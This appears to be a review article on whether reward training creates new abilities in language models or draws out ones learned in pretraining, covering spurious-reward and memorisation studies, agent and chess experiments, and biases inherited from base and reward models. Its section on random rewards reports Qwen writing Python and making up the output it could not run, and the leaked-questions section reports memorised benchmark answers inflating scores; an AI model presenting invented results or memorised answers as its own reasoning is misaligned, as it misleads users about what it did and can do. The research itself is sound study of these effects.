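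Critics can also question whether a model that needs hundreds of tries to solve a problem really has the ability to solve it. A chatbot user who asks one question gets one answer. Given 256 answers to problem B, the user would have two or three right ones and more than 250 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart. Picking the most common answer would help only if the wrong answers were very scattered. Yue and colleagues agree that pass@k doesn't measure practical usefulness, and say they chose it to find the limits of what a model can do.

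A developer can feasibly run a few hundred tries, so if the pretrained model finds a solution within them, the reward did not create it. Extra tries also help other users when a program can pick out the right answer, as tests do for code and a proof checker does for formal mathematics. In those cases, losing the rare solutions during training is a real disadvantage.

### Random and wrong rewards

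If reward training mostly draws out what a model can already do, the reward might not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are its gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
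|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, since a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Other model families did not respond this way. Two OLMo 2 models made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models generally stayed flat or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

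Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must come from something in the Qwen model. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to one behavior. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

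A prompt could bring out the same habit. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. That was about 70% of the gain from training with random rewards. The same sentence cut the score of an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with correct rewards seems to have done more than bring out this habit, since the model used more code at first, then less as its solutions in ordinary language became more accurate.

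Training on random rewards makes tokens that were already likely more likely, on average. The cause appears to be clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. Without it, the random rewards and penalties should cancel out. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% has a band from 40% to 60%. If random rewards push it out of the band on either side, clipping leaves only the pushes that bring it back. A token at 85% has a band from 68% to 102%. It can fall below the band, where clipping leaves only upward pushes, but it can't rise above the band because a probability can't exceed 100%.

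When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped reliably. In their 2026 revision, they write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They also warn against testing training methods only on Qwen models, which many researchers had done.

### Leaked test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's likely answers were often memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

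They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with 5 or 10 steps of calculation, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 tries. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Llama also gained little from the uninformative rewards, but unlike Qwen, it never outperformed its own untrained best of 16, even with correct rewards.

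Memorisation is very likely part of the explanation for Qwen's gains. It also fits Shao's results on competition problems. Random and wrong rewards each added about 10 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which the model can't have seen, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But the arithmetic experiment doesn't rule out the coding habit, because it used a different kind of problem and a reward that gave partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues also found that the model still answered familiar questions correctly after they changed the numbers, which a memorised answer can't explain.

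Later work has not settled how much each cause contributes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internals of models and argued that random and wrong rewards switch them from reasoning to recall. However, it treated every question that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it set out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, took the view that its training problems did not overlap with Qwen's.

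Wu and colleagues found that putting the official chat format around each question substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent improvement during training only brought the models back to the scores they could reach without the format.

The leak also affects the pass@k comparison, since a base model that half remembers an answer could produce it once in several hundred tries and look more capable than it is. The leak can't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing with Llama and on programming problems from late 2024.

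### Agents that act over several steps

A model answering a mathematics problem receives no new information while it works, whereas an agent can search, read the result and decide what to search for next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who the director is. The search for the nationality depends on that result, so no number of single searches can replace it.

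Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds when each try allows up to T rounds of searching. They define two kinds of improvement:

- Capability expansion means that the trained agent can solve at least one problem that the original agent couldn't solve in any number of tries.
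- Efficiency improvement means that both agents can solve a problem, but the trained one succeeds more often on a single try.

They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction tuning. They trained one copy with reward on 200 questions and another on a worked example for each of the same questions. These are the results on 100 questions that need two linked searches, with up to five rounds per try, in per cent:

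| Agent | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77.0 |
| Trained on worked examples | 27.4 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 73.0 |
| Trained with reward | 33.5 | 54.1 | 69.0 | 81.0 |

The reward-trained agent was slightly worse on one try but pulled ahead as the number of tries grew, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. Reward training also kept the agent's searches varied. The agent tried about 45 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the original agent and 15 for the one trained on worked examples.

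Zhai and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that reward expanded what the agent could do. The trained agent solved five questions that the original had missed in 64 tries and missed one that the original had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. Missing a question 64 times also doesn't mean that an agent can't solve it, since an agent with a 1% chance of success per try would miss all 64 times more than half the time.

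Their account of the mechanism is also hard to reconcile with their definition. They say that reward made some of the original agent's existing strategies more frequent without adding many new ones. But with unlimited tries, the original agent would eventually use any strategy it already used occasionally, so by their definition this would not be expansion. On the five questions the trained agent gained, its first search was nearly the same as the original agent's, but it was better at picking out the name it needed for the second search. It seems to have become more reliable at a step the original agent usually got wrong.

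The comparison with the worked examples gives stronger evidence. The reward-trained agent solved nine questions that the other agent missed, and the reverse happened only once. But each question came with a single example, built from a fixed template, so more varied examples might have worked better.

*KARL* (2026), by Databricks AI Research, describes a larger effort to train search agents with reward. The team started from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, and had agents explore collections of documents and write their own training questions. It trained the model to find an entity that meets several conditions and to write reports from biomedical papers. The model also improved on four kinds of task it was not trained on, including calculations from financial reports and solving software problems from documentation. With ten parallel attempts per question, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, the best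 model in the comparison.

Databricks argues that the training did more than sharpen the model (make answers it could already give more likely). The gains on unfamiliar tasks show that the model didn't only memorise answers or learn one test's format. But we would expect the same gains if the training had strengthened general search skills that GLM 4.5 Air already had, so they don't by themselves show that reward created an ability.

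### What the small models say about frontier models

The models in the mathematics experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the training runs lasted a few hundred steps on problems with short answers. Frontier models have since found proofs for open mathematical problems. Nobody had published those proofs, so leaked answers can't explain them, and a proof that passes a full check can't be a lucky guess at the end of faulty reasoning. Yue's result therefore does not establish a limit on what reward-trained models can do.

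The proofs don't show which stage of training made them possible. Frontier models also have much stronger pretraining, and developers combine them with tools and run many copies at once. To repeat Yue's test, someone would have to give the same problems to a frontier base model thousands of times, but outside researchers don't have access to those base models.

In a long proof, greater reliability on each step can amount to a new ability. A base model that gets each of 500 steps right 95% of the time would complete the proof about once in 140 billion tries. A trained model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would complete it about once in 12 tries.

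If a program can check each step as the model writes it, the base model could repeat only the steps it got wrong and would finish in about 526 single-step attempts. Proof checkers catch logical errors this way, but they don't catch valid steps that fail to lead towards the theorem. Reward training could still matter there if it improves a model's choice of steps.

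## Controlled experiments that train both stages from scratch

Outside researchers can test a public base model on the same question a thousand times, but they usually can't find out what text it was trained on. If it gets the answer right once, it may have solved the problem or partly reproduced an answer from its training data, as Qwen did with leaked test questions. If reward training then makes the model reliable, researchers can't tell whether the reward taught a new method or strengthened one learned in pretraining. Repeating the pretraining with different data would settle much of this, but it is far too expensive at the scale of a commercial model. Several groups have therefore trained small models themselves, or invented tasks that could not have been in any model's pretraining data.

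### Chess models trained from the first game

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess because recorded games are plentiful and a program can check every move. The team pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played on the website Lichess, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. The team removed every game containing a position from the puzzles used later.

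The models then went through supervised tuning on 33,000 chess puzzles with reasoning traces. Because the models had not been trained on English, each trace was a list of possible continuations, which the team sampled from a pretrained model. After the trace came the answer, which was the continuation a chess engine rated best. The last stage was reward training on about 62,000 puzzles, where a solution scored 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, with models of four sizes.

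Pretraining loss, measured on games the model hadn't seen, predicted the results of reward training very well. Models with a lower loss solved more puzzles on one try after reward training, and the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reward training increased. Shen and colleagues summarise the relation as

accuracy = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

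where C is the computing spent on reward training and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term is the accuracy at the reference amount, and g is the gain from ten times as much reward training. This gain also depended on pretraining. It grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and, to a lesser extent, with model size. A model with more pretraining therefore reached a higher score and also improved faster. When the team left out one run and predicted it from the model's size and number of pretraining tokens, the typical error was about 2 percentage points.

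The formula can't hold forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to start levelling off. Their estimated accuracy ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and were higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss. These models were the same size and had the same kind of reward training, so pretraining set much of the limit on the accuracy reward training could reach.

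Reward training is still worth some of the computing budget. When the 20-million-parameter model was judged by its accuracy on one try, reward training's share of computing in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With 16 tries, however, reward training hardly helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them, and more pretraining was often the better use of computing. The same pattern appeared when base models overtook their reward-trained versions in mathematics.

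Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints. They then gave each checkpoint supervised tuning on worked solutions and reward training on 24,900 problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reward training, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. But because they used only one model and one body of text, loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The experiment also didn't test whether two bodies of text that lead to the same loss would prepare a model equally well.

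### Preferred moves and buried moves

Chess has few legal moves at each turn, so the team could compare the probability of every move before and after reward training. They did this for a model with 50 million parameters. If reward only made the model more decided, a single formula would describe the change at every position:

new probability of a move ∝ (old probability)^α, with α greater than 1

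Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With α = 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the order stays the same. After 750 training steps, the best-fitting α was 1.35, but this sharpening accounted for only about 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. Even with a separate α for each position, sharpening typically accounted for only about half of the difference.

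The rest of the change depended on how hard the puzzle was. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three, and reward training made it more likely. On harder ones, reward training more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reward training then made the right move the most likely.

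Reward training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, again more often on hard puzzles. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why accuracy rises on one try but hardly rises on 16 tries.

A model that makes a move with 4% probability has about a 50% chance of making it at least once in 16 tries, so making that move more likely is elicitation. But a solution that needs three such moves in a row appears only about once in 15,600 tries. Making all three more likely could therefore amount to a new ability, as making each step more reliable can in a long proof.

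### Combining functions that a model knows separately

The best-known experiment in favour of creation is in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The team started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rather than pretraining a new model, and taught it 25 small functions that change a string of letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess what they did.

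In the first stage, the model saw a function's definition and worked out its output for a given string. The team kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and tuned the model on these examples, so that it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model received problems that combined functions, without definitions. One problem was to compute func_2(func_16(x), 3), where x is "tiheass". The model has to apply func_16 first, which removes repeated neighbouring letters and gives "tiheas", and then apply func_2 to that result. If func_2 repeats a string a given number of times, the answer is "tiheastiheastiheas".

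The team compared three kinds of second-stage training. Two used reward for correct answers, on single functions or on pairs. The third, rejection fine-tuning, had the model answer problems with pairs, kept the correct answers and trained the model to imitate them, over several rounds. All test problems used functions that had not appeared in the second stage. The scores are in per cent:

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
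|---|---|---|
| Reward, single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Imitating its own correct answers, pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reward, pairs | 64 | 27 |

Rewarding the model on pairs of functions also helped it with longer chains. When the team trained on a mix of single functions and pairs, accuracy on chains of four rose from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. On chains of five, its lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with roughly a thousand tries. In the mathematics experiments, the gap shrank as the number of tries grew. Yuan and colleagues suggest that those experiments used problems the base models could already solve with enough tries, so there was little incentive to learn anything new.

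The kind of error changed too. On problems with three functions, the starting model did not combine the functions in more than half of its answers, for example applying only one of them. After reward training on pairs of functions, it never made this error, and most of its remaining mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

The new skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 − 14 + 18). A model trained on the basics of both tasks solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reward training only on combined string functions raised this to 35%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely.

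This is strong evidence that reward can extend what a model does within a feasible number of tries. But the model may not have had to learn the idea of combining functions from scratch. Llama's pretraining data presumably included a lot of code with nested functions. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the reward partly restored a behavior the model had before the experiment.

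### The edge of competence and the role of mid-training

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built artificial reasoning problems from known basic operations and varied the data used in pretraining, mid-training and reward training. They then tested the models on longer combinations of operations and on familiar operations in new settings.

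Reward training raised pass@128, the chance of success within 128 tries, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the reward-training problems were at what the researchers call the "edge of competence", difficult for the model but not out of reach. This could reconcile the mathematics results with Yuan's. If a base model already solves nearly everything in 128 tries, reward training can only make it more consistent, and if it never solves a problem, it gets no reward to learn from.

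A model also needed a small amount of exposure to a new setting during pretraining before reward training could reliably extend its skills there. *The RL Training Recipe*, a newsletter summary of the work by Machine Learning at Scale, puts the minimum at about 1% of the data.

With the same total computing, mid-training followed by reward training did much better than reward training alone. The advantage was 10.8% on problems unlike the training data, according to the newsletter. Mid-training can supply missing skills or bring hard problems within reach, and reward training can then build on them. *OctoThinker* found a similar benefit in larger language models. It mid-trained base models on 200 billion tokens and then on another 20 billion, with an emphasis on step-by-step reasoning. More mid-training consistently made the later reward training more effective, though long worked solutions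 could make reward training unstable and the answers wordy.

Mid-training is now routine for reasoning models, according to IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*. Researchers who compare a released base model with its reward-trained version will therefore often credit reward training with gains that mid-training made possible.

### Whole solutions and component skills

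Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer, because the answer depends on the model's state beforehand. Qu proposes two measurements to replace it. The first, full-solution support, is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within the largest feasible number of tries. The second, primitive coverage, is how reliably it carries out each component skill when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. The weakest component sets the score:

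coverage = lowest success rate among the required steps

If a model performs three steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%. The two measurements give three regimes:

- In amplification, the model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reward can make those solutions common.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model has the components but almost never puts them together. Reward helps only if training happens to produce a complete solution, and otherwise the model needs worked combinations, easier problems first or rewards for single steps.
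- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model also lacks some of the components, and developers should supply them through mid-training or supervised tuning.

A model might also solve whole problems but fail tests of their supposed components. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurements are wrong, or that the model has memorised answers or found a shortcut.

Qu tested the scheme on three small public models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem needed two to four operations and used both F and G. Qu tuned copies of each model on different examples and then gave them all the same reward training. These are the success rates on one try, before and after the reward training, in per cent:

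| Supervised examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only, plus 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

After being trained on F and G separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 tries. Reward training then did not improve the two Qwen models until they had also been trained on a hundred worked examples combining F and G.

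Gemma improved without any combinations because reward training had a few correct answers to reinforce. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each before reward training began. That could be as few as 6 correct answers in 128,000. A test on other problems had found no correct answers, so a score of zero on a benchmark doesn't prove that reward training will fail.

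The results support the first measurement better than the second. Models that had practised only F and 300 combinations failed almost every separate test of G, but they used G correctly in some complete solutions and improved with reward. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring components predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar result with chains of arithmetic problems. When supervised tuning included chains of two, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the supervised examples included no chains, reward training brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. The paper says this is in tension with Yuan's result. Qu's first measurement could resolve the tension, because Yuan's model already solved about 5% of problems with three functions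 before reward training on pairs. It presumably solved some pairs too, so it had successes to learn from.

### Whether reward alone can create an ability

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) borrow the idea of free energy from physics. If a response's energy is its reward with the sign reversed, minimising free energy is the same as maximising reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best solution to that objective only reweights responses the starting model could already give, so a large jump in a test score can come from making a rare response common. Li and Liu attribute the creation of new capabilities to other parts of the training process.

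Supervised tuning fits the same description if responses that are more common in the examples have lower energy. Li and Liu conclude that whether an ability is new doesn't depend on the choice between supervised and reward training. They ask instead whether training expands a model's "accessible support", meaning the behaviours it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Strengthening behaviours that are already common, or that are rare but turn up in repeated samples, is elicitation. Other behaviours require a long series of unlikely steps. They argue that reward can reach these only when combined with something that changes how the model generates attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, feedback on single steps, tools or new information.

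Li and Liu's argument is conceptual, and the controlled experiments provide some evidence against it. They say a fair test should compare reward training with supervised training on answers that a reward has selected. Yuan and colleagues made that comparison, and supervised training on the model's own correct answers did far worse. Their reward-trained model also gained most on long chains with many tries, without tools or an explicit search method.

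In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on single rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After reward training, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more tries. This training first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge valid steps, much like replacing A with C directly after learning only that A becomes B and B becomes C. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers instead helped early on, but progress then stalled because the model picked up many invalid shortcuts.

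Li and Liu could reply that repeated sampling from a changing model is a kind of search, or that well-chosen training problems add information. On that reading, much of the disagreement is about what to call search. The experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues also support the emphasis on the starting model, because new strategies emerged only when pretraining had organised the individual rules into procedures that reward training could later compress.

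### From artificial tasks to ordinary ones

All these experiments sacrifice realism for control. The chess models have at most a billion parameters, and each of their puzzles has only one accepted solution. Shen and colleagues warn against using their figures to predict how language models will behave. Qu's models are almost as small, and applying two operations to five digits is much simpler than writing a proof or a large program.

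Evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) gave models reward training on separate mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training did not reward combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) rewarded this by linking pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reward training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These models could already solve many of the chains without the special training, so in Qu's terms the gains look more like amplification than a new ability.

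Abdulsalam and colleagues used a more realistic starting model, the public Qwen3-4B, which had gone through ordinary pretraining. They used reward training to teach it to simplify logic circuits, which is still an artificial task. Within 16 tries, the trained model found compact solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 tries before training.

Combined tasks may also be better training material than separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills too, while training on separate skills may not be enough for a model to combine them. But in ordinary tasks, it is often unclear what the separate skills are. A math problem can have several valid solutions with different steps, so a model might lack a skill that one solution needs and still solve the problem another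 way.

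## Biases, facts and values carried over from the base model

Tuned models have traits such as a preference for safe bets or a readiness to refuse requests. Many of these traits are stronger in tuned models than in their base versions. Tuning may have created them, or it may have brought out tendencies already learned in pretraining.

### Exchanging tuning data between base models

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues tested language models for errors of judgement that psychologists have found in people. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the chances fall to 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, they tend to choose the $4,000. The bias score is how much more often a model chooses the $3,000 option when it is certain than when it is not. Base GPT-3 scored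 0.00, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 scored 0.24, and text-davinci-003, which also had reward training, scored 0.67.

A low bias score doesn't mean that a model chooses rationally, though, because a model that ignores what the options are can't show a bias between them. In a related test with products of different price and quality, base GPT-3 almost always picked the last option, whatever it was.

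Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which stage these biases come from. They drew a causal graph that separates latent bias, a tendency inside the model, from observed bias, which appears in its answers. In the graph, pretraining shapes the latent bias, which influences the observed bias, and the tuning data might act on either. The graph also includes chance, because the random seed of a tuning run sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. They assumed that chance affects only the observed bias.

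The researchers used two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's developers had tuned it on the benchmark tasks in Flan. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model decides what share of a company's testing equipment to use for a new procedure. One version first asks whether it intends to use more than 74%. If that irrelevant number raises the answer, the model gets a positive score.

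Changing only the random seed could change a score a lot. Three copies of OLMo tuned on the same data scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. Researchers who tuned each model only once could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the data. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, and their correlation with the scores of the developers' own tuned versions was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

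To compare whole patterns of bias, the team treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. A silhouette score shows how well a grouping fits:

silhouette = (distance to the other group − distance to own group) / the larger of the two

The average score over all models was 0.104 when the team grouped them by base model, 0.028 when it grouped them by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. The highest possible score is 1, so even the grouping by base model is loose, but it was statistically significant and the grouping by tuning data was not. When the team used scores for single scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the score was 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for tuning data. Both were significant, so the tuning data also had an effect, though a smaller one than the base model.

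The order was the same for six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, with 0.096 for the base model and 0.014 for the tuning data. This is weak confirmation, because a random split of the six models into two groups of three has a one in ten chance of matching the split by base model.

The main experiment has two larger weaknesses. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining, so effects attributed to the base model could come from any of the three. The tuning was also light, because the team saved computing by training a limited set of added weights and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for favouring the status quo, while the team's copies averaged 0.19 on both. Heavier tuning can apparently shift some biases much further than the tuning in this experiment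 did.

### Latent and observed bias

A base model can show little bias and still determine the biases of the model tuned from it. The scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, suggest how. Each score is how much more often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments that use made-up words. The scores for tuned models are averages over three seeds.

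| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model shows a clear bias. After Itzhak and colleagues tune them, OLMo has a negative score and T5 a slightly positive one, whichever dataset they use. In this case, tuning made a bias visible and the base model determined its direction. But the T5 scores are close to the level the team treats as noise, and the pattern is less clear for the certainty effect, where OLMo averages zero after tuning on Tulu-2.

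A result from *Instructed to Bias* also supports the idea of a latent bias. The base version of Mistral scored 0.03 for the certainty effect, but 0.31 when the prompt included a few unrelated choices as examples, such as one between a white and a black shirt. The tuned version scored 0.29. The examples showed the model only what a choice looks like, so it must already have had the preference for certainty. However, the other base models' scores stayed low with such examples.

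Neither study measured the latent bias directly. Itzhak and colleagues inferred it from what the tuned models had in common, and almost any bias that appears during tuning could be explained this way afterwards. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring it in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They gave models 4,442 requests to choose something at random, 30 times each, and then put every request into 30 everyday situations. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned Olmo 3 always answered "Monarch", and it chose the monarch in 93% of the situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it gave 42 in 73% of its answers, but in only 13% of the situations.

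Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if the favourite answer survives such changes and shallow if it doesn't. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the share of requests with a deep bias was 9.8% after pretraining, 10.8% after instruction tuning and 12.6% after the final reward training. The share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 25.0% and then to 38.9%. These results fit the causal graph well if deep biases correspond to latent ones, and the increase in biases may account for some of the variety that models lose during tuning.

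The share of deep biases stayed steady, but some of the biases themselves changed. Among the instruction-tuned model's deepest biases, the base model had the same favourite answer in 62% of cases, compared with 21% among the shallowest. For big cats, the base model's most common answer was "lion", at 31%. The tuned model answered "tiger" 87% of the time, and the tuning data contained an example with exactly that answer.

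### Values inherited by reward models

A reward model is itself a pretrained language model, adapted to score answers. It can have leanings from its own pretraining, so reward training may not fully replace a base model's leanings with those of the people who compare answers.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Their method developed from earlier work in which some of them had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample could miss. In one pair of reward models with the same developer and preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variants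 of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

The team used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, and both families scored communion words highly. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

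The same difference appeared in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama language models gave to these words, both after pretraining alone and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned models across their whole vocabularies. As in DPO, a change in a response's probability implies a reward, so the team could ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. With p as Gemma's probability for a token and q as Llama's, they calculated

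score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever write. Without it, a meaningless token whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion would get a very high score. "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The team tested 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all of them.

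The public reward models differed in their training as well as in their base models, so the team trained its own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The team also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons.

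That amount was not enough for every base model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and the gap between it and the Llama model remained with 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. That method may also preserve the base model's values.

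The reward signal is therefore partly a product of pretraining, and reward training can amplify preferences that come from it. Suppose raters like two answers equally, but the reward model scores one 0.2 points higher because of its base model. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the best solution multiplies that answer's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the favoured one now appears 88% of the time. If the language model comes from the same family and already gave that answer twice as often as the other, it now appears 94% of the time. A stronger drift penalty would reduce the amplification, but it would also keep the model closer to its original preference.

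This complicates before-and-after comparisons. A value that appears only after RLHF could come from the raters or from the reward model's pretraining, and it is hard to tell which without repeating the training with a reward model built on a different base. RLVR avoids the problem when a simple program checks the answers, because the program has no pretraining.

The evidence mostly concerns one-word answers, and the team's own reward models were small. Raters' comparisons probably contain little direct information about whether love is better than freedom, so the base model's leaning may survive more easily on that question than on those where raters often make clear choices.

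### Facts and truth inside the network

Behaviour alone can't show whether a tuned model reaches its answers the same way its base does. Du and colleagues therefore compared the internals of base and tuned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

To locate facts, researchers gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations. They then gave it a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activations for one token in one layer with the recorded ones. If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", the activations at that token and layer carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the model carried that information.

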